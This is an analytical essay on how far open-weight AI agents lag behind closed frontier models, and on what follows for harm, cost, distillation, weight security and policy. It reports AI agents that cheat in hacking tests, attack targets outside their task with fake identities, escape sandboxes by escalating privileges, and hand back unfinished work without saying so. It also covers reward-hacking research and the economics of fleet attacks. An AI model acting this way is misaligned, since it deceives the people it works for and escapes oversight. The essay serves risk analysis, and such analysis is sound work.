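Whether a weaker agent does less harm overall depends on how often it goes wrong and how bad the results are:

expected harm per task = mishap rate × average severity

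In an example with invented numbers, a strong agent has one mishap per 1,000 tasks and a weak agent has 20. The average severity, in arbitrary units, is 100 for the strong agent's mishaps and 10 for the weak agent's.

| | Mishaps per 1,000 tasks | Average severity | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Weak agent | 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

The weak agent does twice as much harm in total, even though the strong agent's typical mishap is ten times worse. The weak agent would be the safer choice only if it had fewer than ten mishaps for each one the strong agent had. In general, a weaker agent does more harm whenever

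weak agent's rate ÷ strong agent's rate > strong agent's severity ÷ weak agent's severity

Gray Swan's results give some idea of the left-hand side. The open-weight models cheated between four and 55 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, depending on the pair compared, but less often than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios were designed to tempt an agent, so mishaps must be much rarer in everyday use, and the ratios may differ too.

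The severity ratio between strong and weak agents depends on the kind of harm. If an agent has a debit card and the power to delete files, the worst ordinary accident is an empty account and an empty disk. A weak agent can cause that as easily as a strong one, so the ratio is close to one and the better-behaved agent is safer. The damage is limited by the access the user granted, and reckless users grant a lot of access.

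Capability matters more for harm that goes beyond the agent's permissions. In AISI's simulated company network, the most reliable closed models finished the attack six or seven times as often as Kimi K3. If severity differed only by that factor, an open-weight agent that went astray ten times as often would still be more dangerous. But on the hardest browser exploits, Kimi K3 succeeded on none of 41 flaws, while the closed models succeeded on about 20. On those results, Kimi K3 would be less dangerous for harm that depends on such exploits, however often it went astray.

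Rare disasters can also account for most of the average harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. Of these, 1,468 involved negligible harm, 1,373 minor harm, 618 significant harm and 121 severe (irreversible or critical) harm, and the rest were unrated. If negligible harm counts as 0, minor as 1, significant as 10 and severe as 100, the 3.4% of reports that were severe account for 62% of the total harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them, but almost any scale on which severe harm is many times worse would give a similar result. A test that counts mishaps without grading their severity, such as one that measures the share of runs with cheating, can therefore be a poor guide to total harm.

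The reports can't supply the mishap rate either, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident.

### The case for preferring clumsy agents

There is also a good argument that weaker agents are safer, because an agent with an unwanted goal does more damage if it is good at reaching goals. The agents that broke into other organisations in the summer of 2026 ran on frontier models, and a less capable agent might have given up when it couldn't get out of its sandbox.

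AISI's simulations suggest that weaker models are less likely to attack targets outside their assigned task. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI gave it a hacking test in an environment simulated entirely by other language models, and turned off the classifiers that would normally block attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the test more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the victims will install. GPT-6 Astra invented fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts. Weaker models would presumably have been less convincing.

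Bad habits may also spread further in larger models. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. This raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks where the harm was serious from 28% to 78%. The effect was smaller in GPT-4.1-mini, a less capable model. All the tasks were artificial and built alike, so the cheating didn't have to generalise far.

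Other results don't fit the idea that more capable models misbehave more. AISI counted how often five closed models broke the rules in its hacking tests without being prompted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview cheated least, despite its jump in hacking ability. Rogero also claims only that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, which would make a mishap more severe and harder to spot, but not necessarily more frequent.

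The other advantage of a weaker agent is that it tends to fail early, where people can see it. An agent that stalls at step 11 of a 32-step attack has done less damage than one that finishes, and it may have set off alarms on the way. But people only notice a failure if they are looking, and OpenClaw users have complained that cheap models return unfinished work without marking it as unfinished. An early failure can also do harm, as when an agent deletes the wrong file in its first minute.

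The case for weaker agents is strong for the serious, hard-to-stop harm in premise 4, as long as they can't cause it at all. But a reckless user who switches from a well-behaved closed model to an open-weight one probably increases the risk of harm that weaker agents can already cause, such as leaking an inbox or wiping a shared disk. The boundary between these two kinds of harm also moves with every release. If open-weight models match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in 2027 and are still as easy to hijack as Kimi K3.1 Pro, their mishaps will be frequent and severe.

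## Can many cheap agents replace one frontier agent?

Most measurements of the lag compare one open-weight agent with one closed agent. But some open-weight models are so cheap that a user could run dozens of agents for the price of one frontier agent, and a weak agent given enough attempts can sometimes match a strong one.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

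chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

If p is zero, extra attempts don't help. The formula also overstates the gain when attempts aren't independent. A 5% average could mean that the agent always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, in which case 50 attempts do no better than one. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when a program has tests to pass but hard when the task is to pick the one good marketing plan out of 50.

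Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Monkeys*, using models that are now old. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, up to 250 attempts at each of a set of reported bugs in real software. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one. With five attempts per bug, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, compared with single-attempt results of 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

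Still, the formula predicts 58% for five attempts and practically 100% for 250. The model fell short because some bugs were much harder for it than others. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved at least once usually follows a flatter curve,

share solved ≈ e^(a·k^b)

where a and b depend on the model and the task. A curve through DeepSeek's results at one and 250 attempts reaches 80% only after about 24,000 attempts. Some models never got started. The small Pythia models solved no competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each.

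Recognising success mattered even more. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of them in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. But the accuracy of the usual ways of choosing a final answer, such as a majority vote, rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. Hacking is more like fixing bugs, because an agent can usually tell whether it has got into a machine, whereas it has no such quick test for a goal like "grow the business".

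### What the attempts cost

AISI's July 2026 comparison of open and closed models also reported the cost of its hacking tests. A 100-million-token run on the simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore cost about as much as 71 V4-Pro runs, but less than two GLM-5.2 runs. V4-Pro did not get as far as GLM-5.2. AISI based the open-model costs on the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the models on other companies' servers.

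The ratio of 71 to 1 is already out of date. In August, DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's price per million output tokens from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and half that at other times (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The price of cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier request, rose more steeply. It went from $0.003625 per million tokens in June (DeepSeek, *Models & Pricing*) to $0.044 at peak and $0.022 off-peak by September.

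At June's prices, a 100-million-token run could cost $1.19 only if at least 98% of the tokens were cached input. If the price of uncached input rose by the same factor as the price of output, that run would cost about $4 off-peak and $8 at peak after DeepSeek's price increase. The price of one Opus run would then buy about 21 V4-Pro runs off-peak or 10 at peak. Other hosts can set their own prices for the older weights. DeepSeek (2026) announced "major Agent upgrades" to V4-Pro along with the new prices, so AISI's results may understate what the newer version can do.

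Whether a fleet is worth buying depends on

expected cost per success = cost per run ÷ p

If a closed agent costs $85 per run and finishes the attack six times in ten, each success costs about $142. To match that cost per success, V4-Pro at $4 per run would need a success rate of just under 3%, and GLM-5.2 at $46 would need about 32%. According to AISI and CAISI, only closed models had finished this attack before Kimi K3, so both open models presumably failed in all ten of their runs. An agent with a true success rate of 3% would fail ten times in a row about 74% of the time, so V4-Pro could still be cheaper per success. An agent with a true rate of 32% would fail ten times in a row only about 2% of the time, so GLM-5.2 is very unlikely to be cheaper.

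Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts. If 10% is its true rate, nine runs would have about the same chance of at least one success as one run of a closed model that finishes six times in ten. This estimate is rough, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to over 40%. It also assumes that a failed attack has no consequences, as in the simulation. On a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders and spoil the other eight.

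### Long chains

Repeating a whole task becomes a poor strategy as the task gets longer. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 32-step chain about 19% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it about 72% of the time. Six full attempts by the weaker agent make up the difference, but the number needed grows very fast:

| Steps in the chain | Finishes at 95% per step | Finishes at 99% per step | Weaker agent's attempts needed to match one by the stronger |
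|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19% | 72% | 6 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 77 |
| 320 | 0.000007% | 4% | about 550,000 |

It's much cheaper to check each step and retry only the ones that fail. If an agent can try each step up to r times, its success rate per step is

1 − (1 − p)^r

If it can retry each failed step once, the 95% agent completes 99.75% of steps and finishes the 32-step chain 92% of the time, more often than the 99% agent does without retries. The retries add only about 5% to the number of steps. This works only if the agent can detect that a step has failed and the failure doesn't ruin anything that later steps need.

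Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this idea to an extreme. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs one disc at a time. With 20 discs, it takes just over a million moves. They gave each move to a fresh agent that saw only what it needed for that move, and sampled answers until one led every other by a set number of votes. They also threw out badly formatted answers, which tend to be wrong in other ways. The system used fairly small models without extended reasoning and made every move correctly.

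If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At 95% accuracy, requiring a lead of three votes leaves one error in about 6,900 steps. Requiring a lead of six leaves one in about 47 million, so a million-step task would finish without an error about 98% of the time.

The method requires that somebody define the steps in advance and that the right answer be the most likely one at every step. Neither holds for an agent breaking into an unfamiliar network or running a business, where much of the difficulty is working out the next step. Voting on a move in a puzzle also changes nothing until the vote is over, whereas an agent can't always test a command on somebody's server without running it.

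Without checks, weak agents can do even worse on long tasks than the chain formula predicts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers and had them keep a running total as more words came in. The models had all the knowledge they needed and a complete plan, but Qwen3-32B's chance of an error-free total fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and combining parallel samples from a model did not give the same benefit as using a larger one.

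Models that reason before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, completed over 100 steps in one turn, while DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it answered without reasoning. So this weakness may matter less for the open-weight models of 2026, most of which can reason.

### Agents that work together

A fleet can also divide up a job instead of repeating it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four agents across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Agents in a team worked separately, under a coordinator, through open discussion, or with a mixture of the last two. The researchers tried to give teams and single agents the same computing budget.

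| Task | Single agent's average score | Change with a team, worst to best structure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Common business tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. In finance, the single agent scored 34.9% and the best team scored 63.1%. One agent on a finance team could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe and inventory checks to separate agents, although one agent could do both at once, and then used much of its budget on messages.

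Kim and colleagues also found that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If so, users of weaker models should gain the most from teams. But their full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results on data it wasn't fitted to. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* tested the rule on agents that serve users in a preregistered 2026 study. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team did worse than a single agent by 13 and 22 percentage points. With no budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

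Much of the apparent benefit of agent teams may come from having more attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies and found that teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than single agents that could also sample repeatedly or had a matching budget. Teams beat a single agent's one attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they had no advantage once the single agent could sample repeatedly. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote over five answers 74.7%.

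A simple model in the same paper may explain why discussion can reduce accuracy. If each round corrects 30% of the agents who are wrong and misleads 10% of those who are right, accuracy moves towards 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, wherever it started. Discussion therefore improves a group that starts at 50% accuracy but worsens one that starts at 90%.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives another reason. The messages agents send each other can't contain more information about the answer than the full text they were based on, so a single ideal reasoner with the full text does at least as well as the group. Real models aren't ideal reasoners, and a weak one may lose track of a long document that several agents could read in parts.

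Adding agents also becomes inefficient beyond a certain point. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that web-development projects used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination took up a growing share of the work. A much larger group can still share useful discoveries, as the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack did, but those agents ran mostly on a frontier-class model.

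### Harm by volume

Some harms don't require a fleet to match a frontier agent at anything. Spam, simple fraud and scanning for badly secured computers depend mainly on the number of targets:

expected victims = number of targets × chance of success per target

Suppose a fraudster wants a million different messages of 300 tokens each. The output would cost about $600 with V4-Pro, at the off-peak price after August's increase, and $15,000 with Claude Fable 5, at the $50 per million tokens that Rai gives. If one recipient in 10,000 falls for V4-Pro's messages, there are 100 victims. Fable's messages would have to fool 2,500 people to produce as many victims per dollar. The fraudster also needs addresses, accounts and a way past spam filters, all of which may be harder to get than a capable model.

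A cheap model's advantage is clearest on work it can already do reliably. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. Scanning for known flaws doesn't need a language model, since ordinary software does it well. In a fleet of agents, one may find a working attack after many failures, and the others can then reuse it on every machine with the same flaw.

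The lag offers little protection against this kind of harm, because open-weight models can already write a plausible email. Limits on volume are more useful. In June DeepSeek capped simultaneous requests at 500 for V4-Pro and 2,500 for its cheaper V4-Flash. A host could set a lower cap for new customers.

Reckless users seldom intend to send spam, but their agents can cause similar trouble. An agent told to find customers might email every address it can collect. One badly behaved agent, like the one that attacked a Matplotlib volunteer, is a nuisance, but a thousand agents submitting unwanted code could take up all of volunteers' time. Even a small model can start dozens of helpers, as Devstral did in rlerdorf's test.

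More agents also mean more chances for a mishap. With the invented mishap rates used earlier, one strong agent doing one task has a 0.1% chance of a mishap. If 50 weak agents each do one task, the chance of at least one mishap is 64%. A researcher who samples 50 solutions to a coding problem can delete the 49 that fail, but a user who gives 50 agents access to their email and bank account can't discard the failures in the same way, because the agents that fail may already have sent messages or spent money.

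## Can leaks, theft or distillation remove the delay?

The lag exists because open-weight developers need time to build a model as good as a closed one. Leaks, theft and distillation are quicker ways to get a closed model's abilities. Someone trusted with the weights can publish them, an intruder can steal them, or a competitor can distill the model by training its own on the closed model's outputs. A leak or theft copies the whole model, while distillation copies some of its skills.

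### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, and gave the weights only to approved researchers. In early March somebody posted a torrent of them on the message board 4chan, which let people download the weights from one another's computers. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes this as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta sent takedown requests, and one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, but Meta couldn't recall the copies already downloaded.

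In a letter that Senator Josh Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), two US senators called the protections around the release of LLaMA "seemingly minimal". Meta had sent the complete model to outsiders, any of whom could share it. If 500 researchers had the files and each had a 1% chance of passing them on, the chance of a leak would be more than 99%. The senators also noted that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused.

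When LLaMA leaked, it was not far behind commercial products. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called it the most powerful model of its kind the public had been able to download, and the senators compared its text to that of products from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But OpenAI released GPT-4 later the same month, and open models took 14 to 16 months to match it.

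The second leak came from a customer. Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a company with early access. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy. A watermark can help a developer trace a leak, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model. Mensch didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the file.

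According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Miqu beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. GPT-4 was then ten months old, so Miqu was at least ten months behind closed models on that test. Mistral had built Miqu from Meta's open Llama 2, and on most tests it was only as good as or somewhat better than Mixtral, which Mistral had already released openly. The leak therefore changed little about what the public could do.

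If the best closed model leaked on its release day, the lag for that model would be zero, and if it leaked earlier, the lag would be negative. If GPT-4 had leaked at the end of its training, for example, its weights would have been public 218 days before anyone could buy access.

Fewer people could use a leaked model than an official open release of the same size. Large inference hosts would risk a copyright claim by selling access to it, and the biggest models need far more memory than a home computer has. LLaMA spread easily partly because hobbyists could run it themselves. A leaked frontier model would be useful mainly to people who can rent a server or find a host that ignores the developer's legal claims.

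### Stolen weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines how an attacker could steal a closed model. It covers 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. For each one, Nevo and colleagues estimate which attackers could manage it, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. They also define five security levels for progressively stronger attackers.

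*Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes three of these levels. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 deals with cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for developers that are priority targets for state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for level 5, where the attackers may have expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art".

The attackers most able to steal weights are probably the least likely to publish them. A state that puts stolen weights online gives them to its rivals, alerts the developer to the breach and may reveal how its hackers got in. If it keeps them private, its own agencies and companies can use a frontier model without the delay, but hobbyists still have to wait for an open-weight model that is as capable.

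A criminal gang might demand a ransom and publish the weights if the developer refused to pay, and an insider might publish them out of anger or a belief in open AI. The Miqu leak needed no hacking, since the employee already had the file. A developer therefore depends mostly on level 3 security to keep weights away from reckless users. Level 5 matters more for guarding against a hostile state's own use of the model.

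A model stolen by a state could still reach hobbyists indirectly. The state could give it to a domestic developer to distill, and the original owner could not stop this by banning accounts or hiding the model's reasoning. The developer could then release the result as its own open-weight model, and outsiders might never learn why the developer had caught up so fast.

A lab also has to protect its weights from the models it is testing. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that, in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models gained extra privileges and moved between systems to get out of their test environment. An outside thief who got into a lab's network would need the same skills to reach the weights, though the attack did not expose any frontier lab's weights.

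Training methods are harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the 2024 report, identifies 44 ways to steal such methods. Some training methods can be explained in a short conversation or read from a screen. A rival who learns one still has to train a model, so stolen methods shorten the lag without removing it. Rivals can also work out some methods on their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

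### Training on another model's answers

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large set of prompts, keeps the good answers and trains a second model to reproduce them. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

loss = −average of log(p)

where p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote next. The loss falls to zero if the student always predicts the teacher's next token with certainty. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student also learns to reason in a similar way, which is why distillers try to extract reasoning that closed models normally hide.

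The data sets used for distillation can be small. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They used GPT-4o mini to translate the answers and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A teacher model can also grade a student model's attempts or write practice tasks for it.

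DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller Qwen models took about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI's comparison gives a good idea of what carries over:

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH (mathematics problems) | AIME (harder competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
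| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student scores nearly as high as its teacher on MATH but almost a third lower on the other two tests. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest student scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Small students seem to learn familiar kinds of problem-solving much better than broad knowledge.

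Distillation is also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks with checkable results and training rewards the attempts that succeed. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI developer Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a student model its starting point, and that the large gains come from the reinforcement learning afterwards. The author also thinks Chinese labs distil mainly because it is far cheaper than paying experts to write training data. If so, losing access to American models would raise their costs and slow them down but wouldn't stop them.

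The same author thinks Chinese labs distil mainly because it is far cheaper than paying experts to write training data. If so, losing access to American models would raise their costs and slow them down but wouldn't stop them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a distilled model can gain the original model's core capabilities without the matching safety measures. A user's agent could then become more capable without becoming more likely to refuse to carry out an attack.

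Epoch AI estimates that distillation cuts the computing power needed several-fold, though it calls the evidence weak. Its upper bound, from the open model Olmo 3, is a sixfold saving in training data. Many open-weight developers have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, so Epoch AI doubts that distillation makes up the whole difference. In Pilz and colleagues' figures for image recognition, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget takes about 22 months to match the leader's performance. A threefold saving would cut that to about 11 months. Language models may follow a different trend, but several-fold savings could plausibly shorten the delay by months.

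### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges mostly targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, the skills that matter most for autonomous agents. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

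Judging by the number of exchanges, Claude's outputs probably helped MiniMax much more than DeepSeek, at least up to February. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same length, DeepSeek's exchanges would total about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of the number used to distil R1 into the Qwen models.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot has since denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique, and that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property.

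Anthropic later reported much larger campaigns. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of almost three million a day. It attributed over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and nobody outside the company has verified them.

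Anthropic says that Moonshot also used Claude to serve its own customers, secretly forwarding about 300,000 of their requests over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. If so, some people who thought they were using a lagging model were using a frontier company's model, and Anthropic couldn't tell who they were. Resellers create a similar loophole. Anthropic found one running more than 20,000 accounts at once, with distillation mixed in among ordinary customers' requests. Someone Anthropic has banned could presumably buy access to Claude through such a service instead of moving to an open-weight model, contrary to premise 2.

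### Does distillation explain the short lag?

American officials think distillation can remove the delay. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI call it the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

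In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either existed. DeepSeek might have used them for later updates, but not for the original R1, which brought open models closest to the frontier.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the think tank SCSP, reaches a more cautious conclusion. On its reading of the ECI, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the campaigns described in the advisory continued. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation". The later widening is weak evidence against distillation as the main cause of the convergence, although the gap might have grown faster without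 it.

### A student needs a teacher

Distillation ties open-weight progress to closed releases. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If a student ends up only as good as its teacher,

lag = student's release date − teacher's release date

The lag is longer if the student model is less capable than the teacher, and can be shorter if the developer improves the student with its own reinforcement learning. Distillation alone can't reduce the lag to zero, because collecting the teacher's answers, training the student and testing it all take time after the teacher becomes available.

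GLM-5.3 may be an example. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, found its defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Z.ai also used a model from another lab. Opus 4.6 was about six months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3's hacking ability six to seven months behind the frontier. The match is suggestive, but the American government's estimate of a four-month lag is further from Opus 4.6's age.

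The delay can be shorter if a lab's newest model is easier to distill. IBTimes UK cites a report in The Information that Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out about two months after OpenAI began releasing Astra. The report is based on anonymous sources, and no public technical evidence supports it. But a developer can withhold its best model from the public, which leaves distillers with an older model to learn from.

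### Changes to the estimated lag

The measured lag of three to ten months already reflects whatever distillation contributes, so subtracting more for distillation would count it twice. In future, the lag could keep shrinking if distillers extract more from each new model, or grow if closed developers cut them off.

A leak of a frontier model would not show up in the average until it happened. Suppose that five labs have models above the dangerous-autonomy threshold, that each lab has a 5% chance per year of a public leak, and that open-weight models would otherwise arrive six months later. The chance of at least one leak in those six months is

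1 − 0.95^(5 × 0.5) ≈ 12%

With these invented numbers, people counting on six months to prepare would get less than six months about one time in eight, and no time at all if the leak came on the first day.

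## Which policies would keep or widen the gap?

A policy can lengthen the lag by delaying when open-weight models reach all capabilities, or only dangerous ones such as hacking. It can also protect the existing lag, for example by preventing a leak. The table compares the main proposals. Its two ranges in months are rough estimates, worked out under "Chips and distillation".

| Policy | Possible gain | Who has to act | Main cost |
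|---|---|---|---|
| Holding weights back for a fixed time | The length of the hold | Every leading open-weight developer | Honest users and defenders wait too |
| Testing before release | Weeks, or much longer if a model fails | The US and China at least | Queues, and government power over publishing |
| Chip export controls | 2 to 6 months if they halve a developer's computing power | The US and countries that host data centres | A boost to Chinese chipmakers |
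| Stopping distillation | 3 to 9 months if it stops completely | Mostly closed developers | Limits on honest customers |
| Securing closed weights | Nothing in a normal year, but less risk of losing the whole lag | Closed developers | Spending on security |
| Leaving dangerous skills out of open models | Lasts until somebody restores the skill | Each open-weight developer | Weaker tools for defenders |

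Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, which limits what American rules can do. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier on the Progress Index, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Removing every American open model would not change the lag of the best open model, but removing every Chinese one would increase it by 84 days. The true increase might be larger, because American developers built some of their largest open releases of 2026 on Chinese models, according to the Manhattan Institute.

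### Holding weights back

The simplest policy is a waiting period before release, which lengthens the lag by the same amount. According to Axios, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks and cited the model's hacking ability as the reason. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* supports that explanation but doesn't give the length of the delay. It reports that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August. The warnings gave those organisations a chance to fix the flaws during the delay, but two weeks is too short for most people to install an update.

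In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a tiered system in which developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was useful to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other people could use it in a sandbox without getting the weights. National AI safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds, since formal international standards take too long to write. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier.

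They also explain why they don't want to leave the decision to each company. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, an open model, outperformed Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure weapons risks, but the case shows how one company can publish a model close in capability to one that another company keeps closed.

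Tiered release gives approved researchers the weights, which could then leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did. A sandbox avoids this problem, but a model that people can use only in a sandbox is not open-weight.

China may soon have more influence over the release of weights than any voluntary scheme. On 16 October, its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the controls would cover models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and safety. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) adds a third threshold of 10^26 computational operations. The two accounts differ on whether a model must also have been trained on "important data", which is data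 that could endanger national security or the economy if leaked. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold.

The draft rule would not restrict API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It therefore targets transferring weights and running models abroad. But the government also promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. If new releases like Kimi K3 qualify, the rule will cause almost no delay.

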